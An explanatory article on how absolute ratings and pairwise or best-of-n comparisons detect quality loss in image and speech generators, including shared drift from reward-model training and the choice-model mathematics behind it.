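# Absolute ratings and relative comparisons for detecting quality loss in generators

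## How people judge generators, and why a common loss of quality can be missed

A generator is a model that produces images, speech, music or video, usually from a written prompt. No formula can determine whether its output is good, so developers and researchers show samples to human raters, who either score each sample on a labelled scale (an absolute rating) or choose the better of two (a pairwise comparison). These formats are much older than generators. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunication standards, issued its first recommendation on judging television pictures in 1974.

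What a study can find depends on whether it uses absolute ratings or relative comparisons. A loss of naturalness, meaning how far a sample could pass for a real photograph or recording of its kind, is especially easy to overlook when it is similar in kind and size in every generator under comparison. This kind of loss is called shared drift here.

In a hypothetical example, image generators A and B come from different developers. A year ago, both made portraits with visible pores, uneven light and ordinary colours. Both developers have since tuned their models, which now produce waxy skin and unrealistically strong colours. A research team gives A and B the same 100 prompts, shows each pair of portraits to ten people and asks which is better. Of the 1,000 votes, A gets 503 and B gets 497. The team correctly reports a tie, but it would also have found a tie a year ago, so these votes can't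 be used to detect that both models got worse.

The vote is a made-up example, but complaints about the look are common. In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object to "overly smooth skin" and "oily facial sheens" in the output of leading image models. The essay *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes one shiny, bright, waxy-skinned style shared by Midjourney, Gemini and OpenAI. Developers know about the look too. The Black Forest Labs announcement BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents a new model as a way to avoid the oversaturated "AI look".

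### How training can produce such a look

The way developers tune generators is part of the explanation. They first collect human judgements. For *ImageReward* (2023), annotators ticked boxes for problems in an image, rated it on seven-level scales for overall quality, match with the prompt and fidelity, and then ranked a set of images made with the same prompt from best to worst. Developers use this sort of data to train a reward model, a second model that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and outputs a number predicting how highly people would rank it.

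The generator then makes a batch of images for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator so that images like the high scorers become more probable. In the algorithm that Ye and colleagues use, the credit an image earns depends on the rest of its batch: the algorithm subtracts the batch's mean score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four portraits score 6.0, 6.2, 6.2 and 6.8. The mean is 6.3, so only the last portrait lies above it, and the update favours whatever set that portrait apart, perhaps smoother skin and warmer light. Some rounds later most portraits look like that one, and the mean has risen to about 6.8. A portrait now has to be smoother and warmer still to earn any credit. (Other methods do without this trial and error. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained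 Human Preference*, work with a reward whose slope the algorithm can compute, so that it moves the generator straight uphill.)

No part of this loop has to measure naturalness, and the reward model is an imperfect substitute for people's judgment. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that makes performance on the true objective worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it in terms closer to what a rater could check, as reward scores increasing while people judge the images to be of lower quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of gigantic text overlays, which satisfy a reward for rendering text but ruin the picture's realism.

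The process is less obvious with skin. Slight smoothing removes noise and blotches from a face, which may raise both the reward and the naturalness. Further smoothing removes the pores. If the reward model keeps rewarding smoothness, the reward continues to rise after naturalness starts to fall, and a developer who watches only the reward will think the generator is still improving.

Widely used reward models favour particular looks. According to Shen and colleagues, HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones, and earlier work had found that such models favour smooth images with little detail. Training a generator on these preferences would probably make its images waxy and strongly coloured. Two developers can therefore arrive at the same look without sharing any code, if they train on the same reward model or on two with similar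 biases. Among the published methods that Hong and colleagues review, DanceGRPO, T2I-R1 and AR-GRPO all train on a version of HPS. It is less clear what commercial developers use, so a shared reward model is only a plausible cause of a common look in their products.

### Four ways to put the question

The team in the example had raters choose between samples. It could also have had them rate one sample at a time, rate a sample against a reference, or say whether a sample was real.

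To rate one sample, a person looks at a single portrait and answers a question such as "How natural does this photograph look?" The quality scale in ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) has five grades: 5 (excellent), 4 (good), 3 (fair), 2 (poor) and 1 (bad). The average of such ratings is the mean opinion score, or MOS. Researchers also use other scales. Shen and colleagues used four grades (excellent, good, pass, fail) and collected separate ratings for realism, detail, aesthetics and match with the prompt. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) had annotators give a single score from 1 to 5 for both perceived realism and absence of artifacts.

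*Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) showed people two images and asked "Which image do you prefer?" Some studies allow a tie. Others show more than two samples and ask people to pick the best (a best-of-n comparison) or rank them all. The ITU also has a seven-point scale on which viewers rate how much better or worse one picture is than the other, from −3 ("much worse") to +3 ("much better").

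Rating against a reference comes from television engineering. In one ITU procedure, the viewer sees an intact picture, then the same picture after it has passed through the equipment, and grades the damage from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". In another, the viewer grades both pictures without knowing which is the original, and the experimenter uses the difference between the two grades. Generators fit this format awkwardly because a portrait made from a prompt has no original. The nearest substitute is a real photograph of the same kind of scene. Ye and colleagues assembled 1,000 captioned photographs for their benchmark, RealBench, and the captions can serve as prompts. A rater might then answer "Compared with this photograph, how unnatural is the portrait?" The two pictures will still show different faces and rooms, which will partly affect the grade.

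The remaining option is the real-versus-generated test. *HYPE* (2019) describes a version in which people see images one by one, half of them real, and mark each as real or fake. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had website visitors classify 20 images the same way. In a variant, the rater sees a real photograph next to a generated one and picks the real one.

The standards use other names for some of these methods. The ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) lists absolute category rating (one sample), degradation category rating (a sample against a reference), and comparison category rating and pair comparison (both between samples). The ITU approved a newer edition in July 2026. None of these four methods tests whether people can tell real samples from generated ones, a question that rarely arose for viewers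 of broadcast television.

### Positions on a line

Raters disagree with one another, and one rater may answer differently on another day. Statistical models account for this by assuming that each sample, or each generator on average, has a latent quality, a position on a line that raters perceive with some error. The format determines how a rater turns that perception into an answer. In a comparison, the rater picks the sample that seems further along the line. In an absolute rating, the rater reports which stretch of the line the sample seems to fall in, with "fair" covering one stretch and "good" the next. In a real-versus-generated test, the rater says "real" when the sample seems to lie beyond a personal cut-off. The analyst uses many such answers to estimate the positions that best explain them.

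A scale built from relative comparisons has no fixed zero. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen note that the scores they computed for four image generators are arbitrary up to a common factor, and they chose to make the four add up to 100. The total would be 100 whether the generators were all good or all bad.

For the portraits, the line represents naturalness, with real photographs at 0. The positions below are made up to match the example.

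| | A year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0 | 0 |
| Generator A | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Generator B | −0.4 | −1.6 |

A study of these generators might aim to measure any of three quantities. The first is the difference between A and B, which is 0 in both columns. The second is the change in each generator over time, which is −1.2 for both A and B. The third is the distance from real samples, which has grown from 0.4 to 1.6 for each generator. People can easily confuse the three in everyday speech, because "as good as" can mean as good as B, as good as before, or as good as a photograph.

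The vote of 503 to 497 estimates only the difference between A and B, because a choice depends only on how far apart the two samples lie. To measure the change in A, the team would need to show its new portraits alongside ones it made a year ago, and to measure the distance from real samples, it would need photographs. Ye and colleagues report the two kinds of result separately in RealBench, which uses multimodal language models as judges instead of people. Each open model has one win rate against other generators and another against real images, so a generator could beat all the others and still lose to real images nearly every time.

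Of the three quantities, distance from real photographs is the most informative. If the team knows this distance for A and B on both dates, in the same units, it can calculate everything else by subtraction. However precisely the team measures the difference between A and B, it cannot use that difference alone to calculate how far either one is from real photographs or from anything else.

### Naturalness and liking

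So far the line has stood for naturalness, but the team asked which portrait was *better*, and many people will take that as a question about what they like. Ye and colleagues point out that a candid snapshot may be highly realistic and still get a low preference score because it lacks aesthetic appeal. Conversely, a rater can notice that a portrait looks waxy and still like it for its glow. If enough raters feel that way, this year's A will win a preference vote against last year's. The vote would be sound evidence of what raters like, but anyone who took it as evidence about naturalness would wrongly conclude that this year's A is more natural.

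The remedy is to ask about naturalness separately from preference. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen did this by also asking which image was "more plausible to exist" and had fewer odd or impossible-looking things in it. This wording suits a hand with six fingers better than a waxy face, which is hardly impossible. Naturalness also has no clear meaning for some prompts, such as their prompt for a pizza cooking an oven, because there is no such photograph to compare with.

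The phrase "of its kind" in the definition of naturalness also matters for ordinary portraits. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) describes the skin of generated people as waxy, shiny, cartoonish or glossy, but adds that professional and fashion photographs often show perfect skin too. The same face may look natural on a magazine cover but not in a phone snapshot. Raters who do not know which kind of photo they are judging will each apply their own standard.

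Speech researchers have had this problem for longer. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, call naturalness "under-specified" and observe that papers often report it when listeners answered a differently worded question. They also warn that ratings of naturalness may depend on how much a listener likes the speaker. If two synthesizers use different voices, the one with the more pleasant voice may be rated more natural even if its synthesis is no better. An attractive subject could presumably raise a portrait's ratings in the same way.

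### What "absolute" means

Eldesokey and colleagues prefer absolute ratings to comparisons because comparisons depend on the choice of baselines, while absolute ratings avoid explicit baselines. Absolute ratings still might not have solved the team's problem. Nobody asks the rater to compare a portrait with another, but the rater has seen the previous twenty and may judge the new one against them.

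The other samples in a test can affect the score a sample receives. The ITU cautions that judgements from most of its methods vary with the range of quality shown, so it is inappropriate to interpret them in absolute terms. It adds that order can matter, since viewers may grade a badly damaged picture lower than they normally would if it follows a run of mildly damaged ones. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, describe range-equalising bias, the tendency of listeners to spread their scores over the whole scale whatever the actual range of the samples. For such reasons, Cooper and colleagues hold that researchers cannot meaningfully compare a mean opinion score from one test with one from another.

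Suppose the team had collected ratings of A and B last year and again this year, with no other images in either test. Raters who see only waxy portraits may well give a 5 to the least waxy and a 2 to the worst, much as last year's raters did with a better set. The mean rating could therefore be 3.8 in both years whether the two generators had stayed the same or both become much worse.

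## Deciding which loss of quality to look for

The team with generators A and B wanted to know whether the portraits had become worse, but its members may mean different things by "worse". One may be thinking of hands with six fingers, another of waxy skin, and another of faces that smile regardless of the prompt. Training can reduce one of these problems while aggravating another. Raters who answer a single question about "quality" will weigh the problems differently, and the average rating can stay the same even though one problem has become worse. The team should therefore decide which loss to look for before it writes a question for raters.

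### Local faults and global style

A rater can point to a local fault, such as a hand with six fingers or a word that a synthetic voice mispronounces. People with different tastes will mostly agree that it is wrong, and one sample is enough to show it. Researchers can ask raters to mark every fault they find and then count the marks.

A global style is a trait that recurs throughout a generator's output, such as strong colours, smooth texture, a blurred background or flat intonation. It may not be wrong in any single sample, since photographers do blur backgrounds and some people do speak in a monotone. Suppose generator A blurs the background in 95 of 100 street portraits, and photographers do so in 40 of 100. Any one of A's portraits could pass for a photograph, but the blur is too frequent for the whole set to pass. Raters who see one portrait at a time and mark faults will not report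 it. To catch the style, researchers have to name the attribute in the question, show raters many samples together or put real photographs beside the generated ones.

Speech has several global properties that can fail separately. For example, pace can be wrong while pitch and phrasing are fine. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a paper on automatic judges of synthetic speech, distinguishes stress, the placement of phrase breaks, pace, and the fit between emotion and text. All of these belong to prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, which listeners can judge apart from overall sound quality. The researchers made test samples by spoiling one property at a time, for instance by changing a recording's duration. A team planning a listening study could use such samples to check that its raters notice the property it cares about.

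### One image generator, several rewards

Hong and colleagues produced both kinds of loss in a single generator by training copies of Janus-Pro, an open image model, on different rewards. They trained one copy with HPS, which predicts human preference, and a second with Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things named in the prompt are in the picture. They trained a third with ORM, a language model that evaluates whether the picture matches the prompt, and a fourth with HPS and the detector together.

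The global style depended on the reward. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, and adding the detector did not fix this. Training on the detector or ORM alone produced simpler scenes with the object in the middle. Local faults appeared under every reward. They included warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

The researchers collected 202 pairs of images to test whether reward models could detect such faults. The images in each pair had the same prompt, but only one was free of artifacts. A reward model earned 1 point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

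| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

Random guessing would score about 0.50, and with 202 pairs chance alone could move that by 0.07 in either direction. HPS and DeQA therefore did no better than guessing. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA did worse, which means they tended to give the faulty image the higher score. The detector mostly returned ties, presumably because it detects a racket whether or not the racket is warped.

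*Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes the same problem in image models. Optimising only for aesthetics and prompt following produced extra fingers and malformed limbs that were obvious to people but that general-purpose AI judges often missed. A team looking for local faults therefore has reason to be cautious about replacing its human raters with such a judge.

Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the images for realism and aesthetics. In the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, training on HPS raised the aesthetic score from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475. A study that measured only aesthetics would have missed the loss of realism. In the 1-billion-parameter version, both scores rose, realism from 0.355 to 0.452 and aesthetics from 0.379 to 0.612. Perhaps training on the reward removed real defects from the weaker generator's images,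 while the stronger generator had fewer defects to remove and more realism to lose. Results from two models and one automatic judge are too limited to confirm that explanation, but they do show that a study can't infer a loss of realism from the reward alone.

### Clearer words and flatter speech

The best documented case in speech comes from *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a Korean voice for call centres, then trained it further with a reward that increased when a speech recogniser transcribed the output more accurately and confidently. No part of the reward measured intonation.

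As intended, the training lowered the character error rate, the share of characters that the recogniser got wrong, from 2.90% to 2.20%, the lowest of any system in the study. But it also narrowed the range of pitch and left the voice close to monotone. In blind comparisons, 27 people cast 596 votes on which of two recordings sounded more natural in pitch and flow. The researchers converted the votes into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The voice scored 1150.1 before the extra training and 753.7 after, the lowest of the nine systems compared. On the usual Elo scale, this gap of 396 points means that listeners would choose the earlier version about 91% of the time.

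Adding a reward for similarity to the target speaker raised the error rate to 42.63%, and some recordings failed to end. Quality improved when the researchers went back to the original voice and trained it on 200 human preference pairs per round. After the second round, it reached an Elo of 1190.1 with an error rate of 3.60%.

A test of intelligibility alone would have shown the flat voice as an improvement. The listening test revealed the loss because listeners judged pitch and flow, and because the earlier version was among the voices they compared. If every voice in the test had gone through the same training, listeners might have found them equally good.

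That situation is plausible. Shin and colleagues name three other speech projects (F5R-TTS, DMOSpeech 2 and TTS-1) that reward low word error rates and similarity to a speaker, and *EmphTTS* (2026) criticises DMOSpeech 2 and one other system for optimising only such measures. The Korean experiment does not show that those voices are also flat, but it gives a researcher comparing them a good reason to ask about intonation.

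### Why separate generators may drift in the same direction

Developers of image generators can share a bias before any reward training begins if they select training pictures with the same tool. One such tool, the LAION aesthetic predictor, predicts people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). *The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026), an audit of the predictor, reports that developers widely use it to choose training images, including those for Stable Diffusion, and to evaluate generated ones. *The rise of opinionated models* quotes Krea's researchers, who found that it favours blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. Two companies that filter their photographs with it would both start from a soft, bright collection.

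Preference data can also be biased. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied inpainting, in which a generator fills a missing part of a picture. For each prompt, a reward model picked the best and worst of 16 candidate fills, and the researchers trained the generator towards the best. Using HPSv2 as the reward model led to brighter, more intricate and more vivid pictures than using PickScore. With the generator BrushNet, GPT-4 gave the colours 81.3 points after training on HPSv2's choices and 70.6 after training on PickScore's.

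The researchers then looked at 1,000 preference pairs from each of the datasets behind the two reward models. In HPSv2's dataset, the winning images scored about 4.1 points higher for colour than the losing ones, while in PickScore's they scored 0.2 points lower. A new reward model trained on HPSv2's data would probably also favour vivid colour, even if its developer never used HPSv2.

These results also count against assuming that all generators drift the same way, since the two reward models push generators in opposite directions. The effect also depends on the generator's starting point. FLUX.1 Fill made plainer pictures to begin with, and its gap in colour was only 71.0 to 69.8. Training it on HPSv2 gave pleasing pictures instead of garish ones. Shen and colleagues mention a bias towards smooth, low-detail images, which seems at odds with HPSv2's bias towards rich detail, though a picture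 crowded with smooth objects would fit both.

Still, reward models that favor different qualities can make the same mistake. As Yuan and colleagues gave HPSv2 more candidates and more training samples, scores from four reward models, including PickScore, improved, but GPT-4's scores fell markedly in the later stages. Agreement among several reward models is therefore weak evidence that people would see an improvement.

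Annotator instructions may also lead separate datasets to favour the same qualities, though the evidence here is thinner. For example, the reward model VisionReward is built from labels for separate properties such as lighting, colour and detail, and its guidelines describe what counts as bad for each. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, argue that VisionReward overemphasises brightness, positive emotion and a prominent subject. If two companies both list dim light as a fault, the brighter image will tend to win in both datasets, even if the companies share no annotators or pictures.

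Generators can also learn from one another's output. Lee and colleagues report that even a small proportion of AI-generated images in the training data biased their model, so they built classifiers to remove these images.

### What developers say about the "AI look"

In announcing FLUX.1 Krea, Black Forest Labs calls oversaturated textures "a known issue in text-to-image generation". Krea, its partner on that model, blames developers for pursuing measurable skills, such as rendering text, while neglecting "the messy genuine look" of early image models. In the passages quoted in *the rise of opinionated models*, Krea adds that averaging many users' tastes produces a style that satisfies nobody. For example, someone who loves fashion photography and someone who loves minimalist drawings would each be happy with a model tuned to their own taste, but a model tuned to both people's votes would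 suit neither. Krea (2026) repeats the complaint in launching its next model, describing the usual default as "polished, safe, and nice".

These are developers' accounts of their own products, and a company that sells a fix has reason to describe the problem as widespread. Lee and colleagues say in the technical report that high saturation and texture problems were prevalent in their own earlier checkpoints, before preference training, and that a small set of hand-picked images helped to correct them. This detail may deserve more trust because it is less flattering. If it is accurate, reward models are not the only source of the look, and a study should not assume that a generator is free of it merely because no reward model was used in training.

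Black Forest Labs also reports that FLUX.1 Krea is on par with its closed model FLUX1.1 pro in human preference assessments. These assessments measure which images people like, so the two models may still differ in naturalness.

### A chosen style or a loss

Many users may want polish. One user has published *Krea-2-Turbo_clear*, a modified version of a model from Krea, a company that campaigns against the AI look. The modified version restores part of that look by reducing noise, strengthening colour and giving skin a slightly reddish tint. This is only an anecdote, but a preference vote could well favour polish too. A developer who gives most people what they like by default has made a defensible choice.

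Guo and colleagues take up this objection in their position paper. They accept that a majority taste exists and that a system may reasonably follow it when the user expresses no other wish. They object to systems that still follow it when the user asks for something else. To test for this, they had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities usually considered defects, such as blur, gloom or clashing colours. Several generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite. If a generator follows the rewrite, the second picture should look much less polished and score lower on the reward model HPSv3.

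| Generator | Average drop in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|
| Nano Banana (Google) | 9.35 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 4.37 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 3.17 |
| DanceFlux | 1.11 |

DanceFlux is a version of FLUX.1 dev trained further on HPSv2.1 and a measure of prompt match. In about 64% of cases, its second picture fitted the unusual request no better than its first. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures scored highly, but it could also produce ugly ones on request. A model can therefore make polished pictures by default and still be able to make other kinds, an ability DanceFlux seems to have partly lost.

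The reward models had a similar problem. HPSv3 gave the higher score to the picture that the reference judgement favoured for the unusual prompt only 38% of the time. CLIP and BLIP, older image-text models without preference training, did so 91% and 97% of the time, so the difficulty of the prompts doesn't explain HPSv3's result. The reference judgements came from a language model, but they agreed well with people's judgements (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). The conference poster by Guo and colleagues gives a starker example, in which HPSv3 scored the happy face higher 81% of the time when the prompt asked for an angry one.

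Famous paintings also get low scores. HPSv3 gives Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, while polished AI images typically get 10 to 15. These scores point to a different loss, a narrower range of styles, because a generator trained on them would get little reward for painting like Munch, however real its photographs looked. They are weak evidence about naturalness, since nobody expects *The Scream* to pass for a photograph and the reward models were trained mostly on photographs and AI images.

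The distinction helps explain an apparent conflict over the reward model HPSv3. Its developers trained one generator on four reward models in turn, and *HPSv3* (2025) reports that their own gave the most natural saturation and the fewest distortions. Guo and colleagues rank it last. Both findings may be correct, because the developers looked at how realistic the generator's pictures were, while Guo and colleagues looked at whether the reward model could recognise a deliberately unattractive picture.

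For the portraits, the team can separate a chosen style from a loss by writing two prompts for each scene. One might be "a woman at a bus stop", and the other "an unedited phone snapshot of a woman at a bus stop, in flat daylight". The team should also ask raters separately how much they like each portrait and whether it could pass for a phone snapshot. If A's portraits are glossy under the neutral prompt and ordinary under the snapshot prompt, A has a glossy default that users can switch off. If they are waxy under both, A cannot produce the ordinary look on request, and the team can check whether last year's version could. If raters like the waxy portraits anyway, the developer has a reason to keep the style as a default.

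### Writing the target down

The team can put its target into a few sentences before it collects any judgements. Four decisions are enough.

1. **Domain.** Name the kind of sample and the real thing it should resemble. "Phone snapshots of adults" will do, but "portraits" is too broad, since it takes in magazine covers.

2. **Prompts that call for realism.** Leave out prompts for paintings, cartoons and impossible scenes. Say in the prompt that the picture should be an ordinary photograph, and keep a matching set of neutral prompts if the default style is also of interest. For speech, choose sentences whose meaning demands some movement in the voice, such as a question or a correction. A flat reading of a train timetable proves little.

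3. **Attribute.** Choose one property and word the question around it. A study can cover several attributes, but each needs its own question and its own result.

| Attribute | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Malformed hands | "Mark any hand that could not belong to a real person." |
| Over-smooth skin | "Could this skin appear in an unedited phone photograph?" |
| Mispronounced words | "Mark each word that the voice gets wrong." |
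| Flat intonation | "How well does the rise and fall of the voice suit what it is saying?" |

4. **Smallest change that matters.** A large enough study can detect a difference that no user would notice, and a small one can miss a difference that everybody would. The team should say in advance how big a loss would change its decision, and what it will measure the loss against. If raters rejected the skin in 20 of 100 portraits last year, the team might decide that 22 is tolerable and 30 is not.

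For A and B, the finished target might be: "Has the share of portraits with implausibly smooth skin risen by at least 10 percentage points since last year in A, B or both? The portraits are phone snapshots of adults, made from 100 prompts that ask for an unedited photograph."

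## Choosing between samples: what pairwise and best-of-n comparisons can show

The team wants to know whether implausibly smooth skin has become more common in A's and B's phone snapshots. A second vote between the two generators would benefit from a better question, such as "In which portrait does the skin look more natural?", but it would still miss any loss that A and B share. The mathematics of choice explains why and suggests what to add to the study.

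### From latent quality to a choice

Analysts often interpret such votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each generator has a latent quality q, and the chance that one beats another depends on the gap between them:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_i − q_j)))

If the two qualities are equal, each generator wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better generator 73.1% of the votes, and a gap of 2 gives it 88.1%. In practice, the analyst finds the values of q that make the observed votes most probable.

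Louis Thurstone's model of 1927 starts from the random error with which a rater perceives each sample's quality. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

P(i beats j) = Φ((q_i − q_j) / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The √2 is there because both samples contribute an error. If the errors instead follow a slightly lopsided distribution called the Gumbel, Thurstone's account gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The two curves have almost the same shape, so the choice between them seldom matters.

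The usual model for best-of-n comparisons extends Bradley-Terry:

P(i is chosen) = exp(q_i) / (exp(q_1) + exp(q_2) + … + exp(q_n))

This formula, known as the softmax, reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when n is 2. It assumes that the odds of choosing one sample over another stay the same whatever else is in the set, a condition called Luce's choice axiom.

### Why an equal loss leaves the votes unchanged

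Suppose the quality of every generator changes by the same amount, c. Then

(q_i + c) − (q_j + c) = q_i − q_j

Both pairwise formulas use only this difference, so no probability changes.

Adding c to every q also leaves best-of-n choice probabilities unchanged. It multiplies every exp(q) by exp(c), and this factor cancels because it appears in the numerator and in each term of the denominator. So if ten generators have all drifted equally, showing raters all ten at once is no better for detecting the drift than showing them two.

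Elo ratings have the same property. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GenArena*, a benchmark for image editing, use the standard formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

The Elo model is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with one unit of q equal to about 174 Elo points. Adding 100 points to every rating would not change any predictions.

In a new made-up case, A was slightly better than B a year ago, and both have since lost 0.8 on the latent scale. The team also shows raters real photographs of the same kind, whose quality stays at 2.0.

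| | A year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Quality of B | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| A chosen over B | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Photograph chosen over A | 73.1% | 85.8% |
| Photograph chosen over B | 80.2% | 90.0% |

The vote between A and B is the same in both years, however many raters take part, but the votes against photographs change because the photographs did not drift. A best-of-three test with A, B and a photograph would also show the decline, with the photograph's share rising from 61.9% to 78.4% while A still gets about one and a half times as many votes as B.

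The photographs help only if the analyst reports the gap to them. Votes don't determine the zero point, so the software has to set it by some rule. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, describe two common rules: making all the scores add up to zero, or setting one item's score to zero. They recommend the first because it gives the smallest total variance. But if the team applied it here, A would seem to fall from −0.20 to −0.47 and the photographs would seem to improve from 0.80 to 1.33. With the photographs set to zero, A falls from −1.0 to −1.8, which is the full loss. The gaps are the same under both rules, so the team can use either and then subtract the photographs' score from A's.

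To estimate the gap, the team also needs raters to reject the photographs sometimes. If raters chose them every time, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and the team would learn only that it was large.

### How equal the drift has to be

The losses cancel only if A and B lose the same amount on the latent scale. The same visible change can cause different losses. If both developers increase colour saturation by 20%, for example, the generator that started with stronger colours may lose more naturalness.

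When the losses differ, the team sees only the difference. If A falls by 0.8 and B by 0.5, A's share of the votes drops from 59.9% to 52.5%. The team would correctly conclude that A had become worse relative to B, but it would not detect the 0.5 that both had lost.

Vote shares can change even when two generators lose the same amount of quality on average. Suppose A loses 1.6 on indoor scenes and nothing outdoors, while B loses 1.6 outdoors and nothing indoors. A's share of the votes falls to 23.1% indoors and rises to 88.1% outdoors. Over an equal mix of scenes, each generator has lost 0.8 on average, and A's share is 55.6%. Reporting results by type of scene would reveal these losses, but if both generators had lost 1.6 only indoors, the votes would not reveal it even when reported this way.

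Drift may also make the two generators' outputs more alike, and this similarity can itself affect the votes. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as Bradley-Terry predicts for two versions of the same model, and 1.26 times as large for two sizes of the same model. For example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 8-billion-parameter one in 64.7% of decisive votes, when their results against other models implied 60.3%.

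Thurstone's model can explain this. If two samples share most of their features, the rater's errors in perceiving them are correlated and partly cancel. With a correlation of ρ, the σ√2 in his formula becomes σ√(2(1 − ρ)), which is smaller, so the same gap in quality produces a more lopsided vote.

Nobody seems to have tested this on drifting image generators. If the same factor applied to A and B as they converged on one waxy look, A's share would rise from 59.9% to 63.4% with no change in the gap. The team might then report that A had improved relative to B, when both had only become waxy.

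Similarity causes a different problem in best-of-n comparisons. Under Luce's axiom, a new option takes votes from all the others in proportion to their existing shares. Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that a second recording of the same piece of music would take votes mostly from the first. Bakshi and colleagues had four language models choose among three answers, and found that a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled when they pooled the choices over prompts. Within a single prompt, the effect was smaller and was clear for only two of the four models. Still, a team that shows one photograph alongside four similar waxy portraits should be careful with the softmax formula, because raters who like the waxy look may split their votes among the four.

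### When the more drifted generator wins

So far the raters have judged naturalness. If the team instead asks them which portrait they prefer, they may favor the generator that has drifted more, which would be worse than missing the quality loss.

Suppose A's naturalness falls by 1.2, to −0.2, and B's by 0.4, to 0.2. The new gloss also makes the portraits more attractive, which raises raters' liking for A by 1.5 and for B by 0.5. The photographs have no gloss and stay at 2.0.

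| | A year ago | Now, asked about naturalness | Now, asked about preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen over B | 59.9% | 40.1% | 64.6% |
| Photograph chosen over A | 73.1% | 90.0% | 66.8% |

In preference ratings, A has extended its lead over B and narrowed its gap with real photographs, even though it has lost the most naturalness. Adding a photograph to the comparison therefore doesn't reveal the loss if raters are asked only which image they prefer.

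*HPSv3* uses preference wording, instructing annotators to weigh fineness of detail, text, artistry, aesthetics and other dimensions, and then to "choose the one you prefer". The guidelines mention naturalness only within "overall coherence", alongside aesthetic quality and match with the prompt. Each annotator gives a single answer, so an analyst can't tell whether a portrait won because it looked real or because it looked glamorous.

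Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, which makes the estimate of preference more precise, but their votes still don't measure naturalness. The dataset also includes about 58,000 real photographs, but its developers kept only those in the top 10% of their category on an aesthetic score, so a generator that came close to these photographs could still be far from a phone snapshot. These choices are reasonable for a dataset meant to predict preference, but they limit how well its votes can be used to measure drift.

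*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2, a large public collection of people's choices between generated images, in which the preferred image has visible artifacts or unnatural colour. The label is still correct, since the other image may have been worse or less appealing. But because the label only ranks the two images, it doesn't show a generator what a good image would look like. The paper gives examples but no count, so it is unclear how common such pairs are.

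As a remedy, they also took professional photographs and had an older image model repaint the most eye-catching parts, which usually made them worse. Each original served as the winner in a training pair, with its repainted copy as the loser. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 512 such pairs raised its score on DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, from 4.09 to 4.26. Training it on 851,000 ordinary preference pairs lowered the score to 3.96.

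This is encouraging, but it isn't good evidence that naturalness was restored. DeQA did no better than guessing when Hong and colleagues tested whether it could spot artifacts, and most of the other measures were reward models trained on preferences. The researchers also kept only photographs with above-average colourfulness, which could teach a generator the strong colours they are worried about. Eighteen people favoured the new model in a user study, but their preference again doesn't show whether its images looked real.

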